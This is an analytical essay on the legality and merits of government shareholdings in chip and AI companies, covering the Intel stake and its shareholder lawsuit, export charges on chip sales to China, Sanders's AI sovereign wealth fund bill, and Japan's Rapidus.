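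Senator Todd Young, a Republican who helped write the CHIPS Act, said of the federal stake in Intel that "the intent was not for this to happen" (The Denver Gazette, *Todd Young says Trump's federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act*, 2025). Courts usually give little weight to what legislators say about a law after passing it. The scale of the policy may matter more, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, counts about 30 federal deals with companies, though not all rely on the CHIPS Act.

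The government's better argument relies on its broad power over terms, since "payments" is an awkward word for shares. But Intel's deal is hard to defend with either argument, because Intel already had a signed grant agreement and Commerce was adding a condition to support it had already awarded. Commerce also released Intel from many of its building commitments, which is hard to describe as encouraging investment.

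A later award to USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, avoids the first problem. NIST announced that Commerce would receive about 16.1 million shares and a warrant for 17.6 million more alongside the proposed funding. Commerce signed the final award in June, for up to $277 million in incentives and a loan of up to $1.3 billion (Department of Commerce, 2026). Lofgren's letter was about this award, so announcing the condition early did not answer her objection.

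The law is unsettled, so the safest solution is for Congress to authorise share ownership explicitly. Without such a law, Commerce could ask for cash payments that rise with a company's profits, which fit the word "payments" much better than shares do. If it still wants shares, it should state that condition before companies apply and specify what happens to the grant if a court cancels the shares.

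### The Intel shareholder's lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's directors in March 2026. His case is mostly a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on a company's behalf because its board won't. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to act first, but Paisner says in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that asking would have been futile because most of the directors had approved the deal and feared the administration.

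| Claim | Against | What Paisner alleges | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty | Directors | They did not examine the deal's legality or the alternatives, and put their own interests first | Delaware courts normally presume that directors acted in good faith and were properly informed |
| Waste | Directors | They gave away shares for money Intel had already earned or had a right to receive | He must show a trade so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it |
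| Invalid contract | All defendants | No law lets Commerce take the shares | The CHIPS Act's wording may be broad enough |
| Lost voting rights | Directors | The government's promise to vote with the board weakened his vote | The promise affects all other shareholders in the same way |

The plaintiff wants the court to cancel the shares and warrants and award damages. He also alleges that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

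The Trump administration put pressure on Intel before asking for shares. In December 2024, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors that the grant contract was "ironclad". By March 2025, the new administration had put the unpaid money on hold to renegotiate, according to TechSpot. On 7 August, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. Trump later said that he had asked for 10% of Intel at the meeting and that Tan had agreed to consider it.

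In November 2026, WIRED reported on internal documents from the case. According to Intel's notes of a call that August, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told the finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", Stan reports, and said Trump expected to announce a deal that Friday. According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but "noted that rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for instance in its dealings with customers.

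The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later. According to Rosciglione (2026), in *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*, Intel's lawyers dispute the lawsuit's account and say the two sides reached a mutually beneficial agreement. They argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

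These documents are strong evidence of pressure, but Intel wrote them, and Shapiro has not given his account in court. They are also partly consistent with Intel's defence. The phrase "in their current form" suggests that the directors hoped to improve the terms, and the final agreement did improve Intel's position. The deal released $5.7 billion in factory grants, of which Intel had earned but not received $850 million, or about 15%, by late June 2025. Most of the rest still depended on future milestones, which the deal removed.

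Paisner's claim that Intel got nothing of value is stronger for the 158.7 million shares linked to Secure Enclave, the defence chip programme. The government promised to pay Intel on the programme's existing terms, so Intel apparently gave up the shares for money it could have earned anyway.

A company can generally cancel a contract for duress if an improper threat left it with no reasonable alternative. Refusing a new grant is usually a legitimate bargaining position, but threatening to withhold money a company has already earned may not be. Intel could have sued for that money, though a lawsuit could have taken years and damaged its relationship with the government. But Intel is defending the deal, and none of Paisner's four claims is for duress. He uses the alleged threats mainly to argue that the directors could not make an independent decision.

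Commerce moved the case from Delaware's Chancery Court to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Justia's docket, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), shows that the case went to Judge Richard Andrews. Intel and its directors asked him to dismiss it in May, as did Lutnick and the department. The hearing is scheduled for 10 December 2026.

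At this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. So if Andrews lets the case continue, he will not have found that the government coerced Intel. He may also dismiss it for a procedural reason, such as Paisner's failure to ask the board first, without ruling on Commerce's authority.

The general law on duress is well established, but there is little precedent for a government taking shares in return for grants it has already promised. Officials can lower the risk of a duress claim by making the offer in writing, giving the board several weeks and access to independent legal advice, and both stating and ensuring that refusal will not affect existing grants, licences or contracts.

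### Export taxes and licence fees

The payments the government sought from Nvidia and AMD for chip sales to China raise a constitutional problem that the Intel shares do not. Article I, section 9 of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. Congress can't waive this rule by passing a law. The Supreme Court has applied it strictly, ruling in 1996 that even a general tax on insurance premiums could not apply to policies covering exported goods in transit.

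The government can charge exporters for a service, but the fee has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a port. A 15% share of chip revenue would probably fail the same test. If Nvidia sold $1 billion of chips, it would owe $150 million, and reviewing its licence application could hardly cost that much.

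The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also states that "no fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. The government could argue that a share of later sales is not an application fee, but this argument is weak if officials will grant the licence only after the company agrees to pay.

The government could also argue that the payment is voluntary. But in 1918 the Supreme Court let a railroad recover an unlawful fee it had paid Missouri for permission to issue bonds. The payment was not voluntary, because the railroad had no practical way to sell the bonds without that permission. Nvidia was in a similar position, since it could not sell the chips to China without a licence.

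The 25% tariff that replaced the later revenue share is easier to defend. It is a charge on imports under a national security law, so the licence-fee ban doesn't clearly apply. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres and applies to chips on their way to China. The Supreme Court has long read the export rule to cover charges imposed on goods because they are meant for export, so a court might treat the tariff as a charge on exports. The government could reply that foreign-made chips passing through the United States for testing are not the kind of exports the rule protects.

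Few people could bring the question to court:

- **The companies.** Nvidia and AMD could seek refunds of anything they paid, within the legal deadlines, and the importer could challenge the tariff in the Court of International Trade. But they need the government's permission for future sales.
- **Other exporters.** A company that lost a licence because it refused to pay would have a direct injury, though Congress has exempted export licensing from most ordinary court review of agency decisions.
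- **Shareholders.** They could sue on the company's behalf, as Paisner did, but would struggle to show harm if the alternative was no sales to China at all.
- **Taxpayers, members of Congress and Chinese customers.** Federal courts would usually turn them away. Customers may have paid higher prices, but they did not pay the charge to the government.

An unlawful charge could therefore survive because nobody who can sue wants to. The law clearly forbids export taxes, which makes the original 15% arrangement very risky, while the tariff is a closer case. A government that wants a share of these profits could collect it through a general tax on companies' net income, which the Supreme Court has allowed even when the income comes from exports.

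### When a state may own shares or give money away

Many states lost money on canals and railroads in the nineteenth century and then changed their constitutions to prevent a repeat. Ohio's constitution forbids the state to become a "stockholder" in any company. Texas's bars the legislature from letting counties and cities become stockholders, so Haskell County could not simply have asked for shares in its data centre. Arizona's ban covers both the state and its local governments. Some states make exceptions for pension funds or development programmes.

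A state that can't own shares may be able to get a similar return in cash. For example, a contract could require a company to pay the state 1% of any increase in a data centre's value when it sells the site. If the value rose by $2 billion, the state would receive $20 million. Officials should still get a legal opinion, because a court may ask whether the contract effectively gives the state a stake in the business.

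The same constitutions often forbid gifts of public money to private companies. Courts differ on what counts as a gift, and many accept jobs and growth as a public purpose that justifies the spending. Texas amended its constitution in 1987 to make clear that economic development can be a public purpose, and it separately allows local property tax abatements. Arizona is much stricter. Its supreme court ruled in 2021 that a city could not pay a private university to open a campus merely because the local economy would benefit. The university had to promise the city something of roughly equal value in return.

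Under a rule like Arizona's, Haskell County could count the yearly payments and money for deputies in its agreement, but not the hoped-for growth in local shops. The law on gifts is fairly settled within some states but varies widely between them. A contract is safer if it lists what the company must deliver, puts a value on each item and makes the promises enforceable. Some courts are more lenient with tax breaks than with cash grants because the government pays nothing out.

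When a county asks for money in return for a building permit, the Supreme Court requires the demand to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A county could charge a data centre $5 million for a road that its traffic will damage, but would have trouble defending a $5 million charge for an unrelated swimming pool. The county has more freedom if it asks for the pool money in return for a tax abatement, since the company has no right to an abatement.

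### Changing a promise already made

The federal Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", but courts uphold some laws that do. They ask whether a new law substantially impairs a contract and, if so, whether the law is a reasonable way to serve an important public purpose. They are more suspicious when the law lets a state escape its own financial promises.

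The protection depends heavily on what the state promised. A tax exemption that exists only in a statute is usually a policy, which the next legislature can repeal. A signed agreement with a fixed term and investment commitments, like Amazon's in Ohio, is much more likely to be a contract. Washington's exemption certificates fall in between, so the operators who objected to losing theirs have an arguable case. But Washington's constitution forbids the state to contract away its power to tax corporations, which favours the legislature.

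Courts also read tax promises narrowly. A state that has promised not to charge sales tax on servers until 2055 can still tax electricity, as Virginia did in 2026, unless the contract also rules out new taxes on data centres. The basic rules are long settled, but the result depends on the wording of each agreement. A state can keep more freedom to change its taxes by specifying which tax and which purchases the exemption covers, setting a short term, and reserving the right to change the rules for later purchases.

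The ban on impairing contracts applies only to states. Congress can pass a law that breaks a federal contract, but the government may then have to pay damages.

### Taxing one industry or out-of-state companies

A state can usually tax data centres more heavily than other businesses. Under the federal Constitution it needs only a rational reason for the difference, such as data centres' demands on the electricity grid. Singling out data centres may be bad tax policy, as Lautz and colleagues argue, but that doesn't make it unconstitutional. Many state constitutions are stricter and also require taxes to be uniform within each class of taxpayers or property. A tax with a clear definition that covers every large data centre is therefore safer than one that names particular companies or seems to fit only a few.

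States have much less freedom to favour local companies. A state tax on interstate business must generally apply to activity with a real connection to the state, tax only the state's fair share of that activity, not discriminate against interstate business, and be fairly related to the services the state provides. Virginia's electricity tax appears to meet all four requirements, because it covers only electricity used in Virginia and charges every data centre the same rate.

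A state's power to tax data centres depends little on where their customers are. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a Montana tax of up to 30% on coal, even though buyers in other states used most of it. But in 1994 it struck down a Massachusetts scheme that charged all milk dealers and gave the money to Massachusetts farmers. A data-centre tax with rebates only for locally owned operators would have the same flaw.

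A state tax on AI tokens would be riskier than one on electricity. The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids states to impose discriminatory taxes on online commerce. If a state taxed an AI company's written translation but not a human translator's, the company could argue that the tax discriminates against a service because customers buy it online. The law on discrimination against outsiders is fairly settled, but how it applies to tokens is not. A legislature can reduce the risk by taxing electricity or computing capacity within the state, or by taxing equivalent services at the same rate however customers buy them.

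Even an unlawful incentive may be hard to challenge in federal court. In 2006 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against Ohio's tax credit for a Jeep factory because paying state taxes did not give residents standing to sue. Many state courts are more willing to hear taxpayers, so residents as well as rival companies may challenge a county's deal there.

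## The case for and against public ownership

In 2026 politicians and AI companies began to discuss giving the public shares in companies that develop AI models, as well as in chip makers. The proposals range from a gift of 5% of OpenAI to a law that would take half of every large American AI company. Unlike the Intel deal, most would apply whether or not the company receives public support.

### From chip makers to AI developers

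Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* goes furthest. The bill would make any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales pay a one-time tax in new shares, giving a sovereign wealth fund (a pool of investments owned by a government) 50% of the company. It covers developers of large AI models, AI data centres, makers of the chips those centres use, and makers of advanced robots.

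The threshold is low for a data centre. At Epoch AI's cost estimate, the operator of a 24-megawatt site would need about $200 million a year just to cover its costs. A company whose AI sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half of the company. The bill combines the sales of companies under common control, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by splitting in two.

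A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate out its AI business, and the fund would own half of that business only. The president would choose seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would cast the fund's votes and name as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's other owners.

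Half the shares would usually give the fund control. If the holders of a tenth of the other shares didn't vote, the fund would cast 50 of every 95 votes. It would also receive half of each class of shares, so a founder who held 60% of the votes through special shares would keep 30%.

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 a person, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the fund would need that $350 billion in cash. If the companies paid out 1% of their value in dividends, it would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Under the bill, the fund can't be forced to sell its shares to make the payments, so it might have to borrow the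 rest or pay out less.

The senator's office also makes the misleading claim that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if the companies lost 40% of their value, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $4.2 trillion and its payments would shrink with it.

OpenAI has proposed a milder form of public ownership. In April 2026 it called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), it was in "very preliminary" talks about giving the government 5% of the company and hoped other developers would do the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

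President Trump had already welcomed the idea. He told reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in AI developers and that "it would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them in Trump Accounts, the government's new savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*).

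Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and universal investment accounts that would prioritize people whose jobs AI threatens. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid by the federal government. *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that he and his company SpaceX, which also develops AI, plan to give two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account. The gift would make children shareholders without giving the government any votes.

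| Proposal | What the public would get | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company, with votes and board seats | Levy on all companies above the threshold | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | A stake for every citizen, of no stated size | Policy proposal | Not enacted |
| OpenAI's reported 5% stake | 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of its rivals | Voluntary gift | No public agreement |
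| Trump's stakes in AI developers | Not specified | Not specified | No public terms |
| SpaceX and Musk's gift | Two shares for each active Trump Account | Voluntary gift | Promised |

Unlike Intel's shares, none of these is formally a condition for public support. But a gift can become one in practice. When OpenAI's talks became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. If officials favoured donors, the gift would be a payment for permission, much like the revenue share on chip sales to China. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour.

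Every proposal for a federal fund would probably need Congress to authorise the stakes, because the CHIPS Act doesn't cover AI developers. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order can't create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Sanders's bill would provide that authority, but Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

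### How a tax paid in shares works

Sanders took the idea from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. The company pays the tax by issuing new shares to the government. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but each share represents a smaller part of the company. To give the government a fraction r of the total, a company with N shares must issue N × r/(1 − r) new ones. A 50% tax therefore doubles the number of shares, while a 5% tax adds about 5.3%.

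Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and has a billion shares worth $100 each. The government can acquire 20% of it, or 250 million new shares, in several ways:

| How the government gets its 20% | New money for the company | Value of the company afterwards | Value of each share | Value left to the other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax paid in shares | None | $100 billion | $80 | $80 billion |
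| Purchase at the market price | $25 billion | $125 billion | $100 | $100 billion |
| Exchange for a $25 billion grant that investors already expected | None beyond the expected grant | $100 billion | $80 | $80 billion |

A purchase reduces the other owners' percentage but not their wealth, while a tax reduces both. Exchanging shares for a grant that was already certain affects the other owners in the same way as the tax, which is why an Intel shareholder could complain of waste. Intel's actual deal falls between the last two rows, because the company might not have earned all of its grants.

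A tax in shares has practical advantages over one in cash. Officials don't have to value the company, because they can collect 5% of the shares, for example, without knowing what they are worth. The tax also applies to companies that aren't yet profitable and would owe no income tax for years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that companies could hand over the same mix of shares that investors already hold, shares in a separate company that owns only the AI business, or a new kind of share with terms set by law. The bill combines the first two.

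It differs in size from the professors' design, which did not envisage a controlling stake. They accept that the tax would reduce investment in AI to some extent.

The bill would also tax later share issues, so the tax is only partly "one-time". Suppose a company is worth $500 billion after paying the initial tax, with the fund and private owners holding half each. It then sells $50 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth what it cost, and must give the fund an equal number of shares. The company is now worth $550 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $250 billion to $275 billion. The new investors hold $50 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $225 billion, a loss of $25 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $100 billion, twice its cost.

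This is a serious flaw in a tax on an industry that needs so much capital. Companies could avoid it by borrowing instead of selling shares, but heavy debt would make them more likely to fail. A better rule would exempt shares sold for cash at a fair price and tax only those issued cheaply to insiders. The fund's percentage would then fall over time without reducing the value of its stake.

R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* objects that the bill taxes gross receipts and so takes money AI developers need to reinvest. But receipts only determine which companies owe the tax, and the initial payment requires no cash. The tax on later shares, however, would do much of the damage R Street fears.

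Owners would almost certainly sue, and they could argue that the government is taking their property and must pay for it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that new shares only dilute the old ones, but they concede that courts have not decided whether shares are interchangeable enough to count as a tax payment. Owners could also call the levy a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill labels it an excise tax, though Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that its economic effect resembles a property tax.

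### A fair return for the public

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth. DeHaven objects that Norway and Alaska built their wealth funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The Hoover Institution adds that AI's value, unlike oil's, depends on continued innovation by private companies, which a levy could discourage.

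Sanders's argument supports making companies pay something if they trained models on other people's work, but his bill matches it poorly. The bill would tax chip makers and data-centre operators that have never trained a model. A developer that paid for its training data would owe the same percentage as one that didn't. The money would go to everyone equally, rather than to the writers and artists whose work was most useful.

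The case for public ownership is stronger when the public has put up money that it could lose. A government that pays for part of a factory can reasonably ask for part of the gain, as a private investor would. But this justifies only a stake in proportion to the support, and many AI developers have received little direct federal money.

A government that only wants more of the profits can also raise the corporate tax rate. At the current 21%, a company with $100 of taxable profit pays $21 and keeps $79. If the government also owned 5% of the company, its share of the $79 would be $3.95, for a total of $24.95. A tax rate of about 25% would bring in the same amount without making the government an owner. To match a 50% stake, the rate would have to be 60.5%.

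Shares have some advantages over a higher tax rate. They give the government a claim on profits that deductions shield from tax, and the government can sell them before the profits arrive. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, prefer a compulsory share tax to a voluntary gift of shares. The best reason for this preference may be that the tax treats large companies alike, whereas a company making a gift chooses how much to give and when.

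### A share of capital income

If AI replaces many workers, more of the country's income will go to company owners and less to employees. Tax revenue from wages would fall just as more people needed help. A public fund that owned AI companies would gain in the same circumstances, so it would work like insurance. Bearer-Friend said in GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that people would then be "holding capital instead of just depending on wages".

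This is the best argument for a permanent public fund, but a small stake would provide very little insurance. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $7. A 5% stake in all the companies in Sanders's estimate would give each person about $100 a year.

Equity stakes in AI developers might also be poor insurance, because the developers are competing on price and much of the gain from AI could go to their customers. If a supermarket chain replaced its office staff with cheap AI, its shareholders might profit more than OpenAI's. A fund that held shares across the whole stock market would capture those gains too, and lose less if the AI boom ended badly.

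### The owner that also regulates

The federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and sometimes subsidises them. DeHaven argues that it can't stay neutral in these roles if it also owns part of the companies. Suppose it held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and delaying an unsafe model would cut the company's value by 10%. The delay would cost the government $5 billion, or $50 billion if its stake were 50%.

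The government already has an interest in these companies' success because it taxes their profits, as a defender of public ownership could point out. But the corporate tax applies to all companies, so the Treasury has little reason to care which one wins. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. Equal stakes in all the main developers would remove that preference, but the government would then profit if they competed less and charged more. The bill bars the fund from using its votes to coordinate competitors, which addresses only the most obvious version of this problem.

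The same conflict can affect contracts and permits. Suppose a part-owned company bids $1.05 billion for a federal contract, $50 million more than its rival, and would make a 20% profit, or about $166 million after tax. A government with a 10% stake would get back less than $17 million, so it would lose money by favouring the company. With a 50% stake it would get back $83 million, which exceeds the extra $50 million, so the more expensive bid would look like the better deal for the Treasury.

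When the government's stake is small, the greater danger is political. Officials who have publicly praised a deal don't want the company to do badly. During the Intel negotiations, a Commerce Department lawyer suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel with customers. A rival in which the government owns no shares may reasonably wonder whether officials will treat it equally.

### An implied promise of rescue

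Investors may expect the government to rescue a company it partly owns. If they do, they will lend to it at lower interest rates, and the company can take larger risks. If that expectation cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, the company would receive a subsidy worth $1 billion a year that would not appear in any budget.

AI developers have reason to want such protection. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion for the whole year, according to Lichtenberg. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

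Sanders's bill would forbid the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress could still use other money, and it would face intense pressure to do so if the failure threatened everyone's yearly payment. On the other hand, the government may feel forced to rescue a very large company even if it owns none of it. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had private shareholders and no formal guarantee, yet lenders assumed that the government would rescue them, and in 2008 it did.

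### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

During the financial crisis, the government bought shares in hundreds of banks, the insurer AIG, and the car makers General Motors and Chrysler. It also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The table uses the government's own totals, which include dividends, interest and proceeds from share sales.

| Rescue | Public money | Recovered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
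| Banks | $245 billion | About $275 billion | +$30 billion |
| AIG | Up to $182 billion committed | About $205 billion | +$23 billion |
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | $39 billion | −$10.5 billion |
| Chrysler | $12.5 billion committed | $11.2 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | About $191 billion | About $301 billion in dividends | +$110 billion |

These results show that a government can own large companies and get most or all of its money back. But they understate the cost of the rescues because they don't include compensation for the risk that taxpayers took when no private investor would. Saving jobs was the reason for the car-maker rescues, yet the results don't count the jobs saved. They are also a poor guide to the likely return on AI shares today, because the government invested during a panic in 2009, whereas a buyer in 2026 would pay prices that reflect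 far more optimism.

The rescues are more useful as evidence on conflicts of interest. A change of ownership normally limits how far a company can use old losses to reduce its tax. The Treasury issued notices that exempted companies it had rescued, which made its own shares in them more valuable. In 2010, when regulators were investigating Toyota's recalls, some critics suspected them of helping General Motors, which was 61% government-owned. There was no good evidence for this, but suspicion alone damages trust in a regulator.

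Politicians also interfered in business decisions. Representative Barney Frank persuaded General Motors to delay closing a parts warehouse in his district, and Congress gave a right to arbitration to dealers that the car makers had dropped. Yet the Treasury generally kept out of daily management, as it had promised, and sold its last General Motors shares in 2013 despite the loss. Political control was a real but limited problem. It would be harder to limit under Sanders's bill, because influencing companies is one of the bill's main aims.

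### Passive or voting shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have voting rights because owners can get information directly and act before harm occurs, while regulators often react afterwards. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The American Action Forum, which favours free markets, warns that officials in the boardroom would delay new products.

| Issue | Passive stake | Voting stake |
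|---|---|---|
| Income for the public | Depends on dividends and share price | The same, but the government may vote for policies that reduce profits |
| Conflict with regulation | Officials benefit from a higher share price | Officials may also have to judge decisions that the government's directors approved |
| Contracts and permits | Some reason to favour the company | More, because failure would reflect on the government's directors |
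| Expectation of rescue | Present | Stronger, because the government shares responsibility for what went wrong |
| Political control | Officials can still threaten to sell | Politicians can press for decisions on jobs, sites and products |

Voting shares also involve a trade-off between influence and impartiality. A government with 5% of the votes could rarely change a decision about releasing a model, and one with enough votes to change it would have a large financial interest in the outcome. Safety law avoids both problems because it can require every developer to share information and delay a dangerous release, including developers in which the public owns nothing. Passive shares combined with ordinary regulation are therefore usually better than voting shares.

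The bank rescues offer a useful compromise. Most of the government's shares carried no ordinary votes, but the Treasury could choose two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends. An AI agreement could likewise give the government votes only after a specific breach, such as failing to build a subsidised plant.

### Safeguards

Several rules would reduce the conflicts without removing them:

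- An independent fund should hold the shares, and its managers should have no role in regulating, subsidising or buying from the companies. The government did something similar in 2009, when it put its stake of nearly 80% in AIG under three independent trustees.
- The fund should own the same percentage of each major competitor, or a broad range of companies, so that it has no favourite.
- Managers should publish every vote. Sanders's bill requires this each quarter.
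- Agencies should disclose the government's stake when they award a contract or permit to a part-owned company and explain their choice in writing. Losing bidders should be able to appeal.
- Any rescue should need a new vote in Congress, whatever money it uses.
- The law or contract should say when and how the government will sell.

Sanders's bill has strong rules against personal conflicts of interest, barring commissioners from owning shares in the AI companies and from working for one for five years after leaving. The commission's independence is less secure. It would sit inside the Treasury, and the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who may both belong to the president's party, would supply the lists of candidates. The president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or poor performance, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to impose such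 limits. The bill also gives commissioners five goals without ranking them, so they could defend almost any vote.

The bill has no plan for selling the shares because it aims to create a permanent fund. The fund could still gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad range of others, which would maintain an income while reducing the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them.

A stake taken in return for support should end once it has served its purpose. The bank rescues gave banks a reason to repay, because the dividend they owed the government rose from 5% to 9% after five years. Ten large banks repaid $68 billion in June 2009, less than a year after receiving it, partly to escape limits on pay. The agreements with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no end date, and in 2025 the government still controlled both.

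## Terms used outside the United States

Japan already has the kind of stake suggested by the bank rescues. Its government is the largest shareholder in the chip maker Rapidus but normally holds little more than a tenth of the votes, and it would gain many more if the company got into trouble. A chip plant in Dresden must share unexpectedly high profits with Germany, and public funders of the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" will receive computing time. India subsidises computing for its own AI developers, and Britain lets councils keep more of the property tax from new data centres.

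### Japan: many shares, few votes

Rapidus wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in the world, in Hokkaido from the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). This will cost more than ¥4 trillion, and later generations of chips at least ¥3 trillion more, according to *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, an outline of the company's plan from Japan's industry ministry (METI).

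Most of the public money for Rapidus so far has paid for research rather than shares. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* lists up to ¥1.72 trillion of research support through fiscal 2025 and another ¥631.5 billion for fiscal 2026, a total of about $15 billion. The government invested ¥100 billion in shares in February 2026, when 32 companies and other investors put in ¥167.6 billion, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports that the government added ¥150 billion in June. In October the ministry disclosed plans to invest another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, which would bring the government's equity investment to ¥650 billion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

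The government's share of the votes doesn't grow with its investment. In normal times it can't exceed the largest private shareholder's by more than one percentage point, a limit that gave the government 11.5% in February. The rest of its shares carry no votes. METI wants Rapidus to make decisions quickly, and worries that a state-controlled company could lose customers and funding because of political or diplomatic tensions.

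METI's conditions let the government convert its non-voting shares in Rapidus into voting ones in three kinds of emergency: Rapidus is likely to become insolvent despite efforts to recover, a key executive can't work for a long time, or someone uncovers fraud or another serious breach. The government must also have talked to the company and failed to find a realistic way to fix the problem.

The table shows what fraction of the cash invested in shares comes from the state. If every investor pays the same price, this fraction roughly determines the state's emergency votes.

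| Stage | State | Private investors | State's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | ¥100 billion | ¥167.6 billion | 37% |
| June 2026 | ¥250 billion | ¥167.6 billion | 60% |
| State plan, with no more private money | ¥650 billion | ¥167.6 billion | 80% |
| State plan, with private target met | ¥650 billion | ¥1 trillion | 39% |

Press reports give similar figures. The government could have taken up to 40% of the votes after the February investment, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*, and up to 60% after the June investment, according to Nation Thailand. METI wants the state's share of votes in an emergency to be as close as possible to the two-thirds needed for major shareholder decisions. But if private investors put in the ¥1 trillion hoped for in the plan, the state's share will fall well short of two-thirds.

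The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto specific decisions however many votes it has. These include dissolving or merging the company, issuing new shares and selling important core technology. The list is much more precise than the exceptions in Intel's agreement. However, it doesn't include delaying or shrinking a factory, so the government has to use its control over future funding to prevent that. Japan's Industrial Structure Council, which advises the ministry, backed the plan on condition that officials monitor its progress. The Diet, Japan's parliament, must also approve the money each year.

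The state pays the same price per share as private investors and receives equivalent dividends. It can sell its shares after Rapidus lists on the stock market, which the company hopes to do around fiscal 2031. But to recover the approved research money as well, its ¥650 billion of shares would have to rise to about 4.6 times their purchase price. The government also plans to get more shares in exchange for factory buildings and equipment that it paid for, worth several hundred billion yen, TrendForce reports.

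Rapidus has made progress, but not enough to show that the investment will succeed. It made working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. By April 2026 it was in talks with more than 60 potential customers and had reached rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). In July 2026 it still had no customer committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

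In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described reported trouble with the memory cells built into processors, which could delay production. Rapidus said that month that it was still working towards mass production in fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

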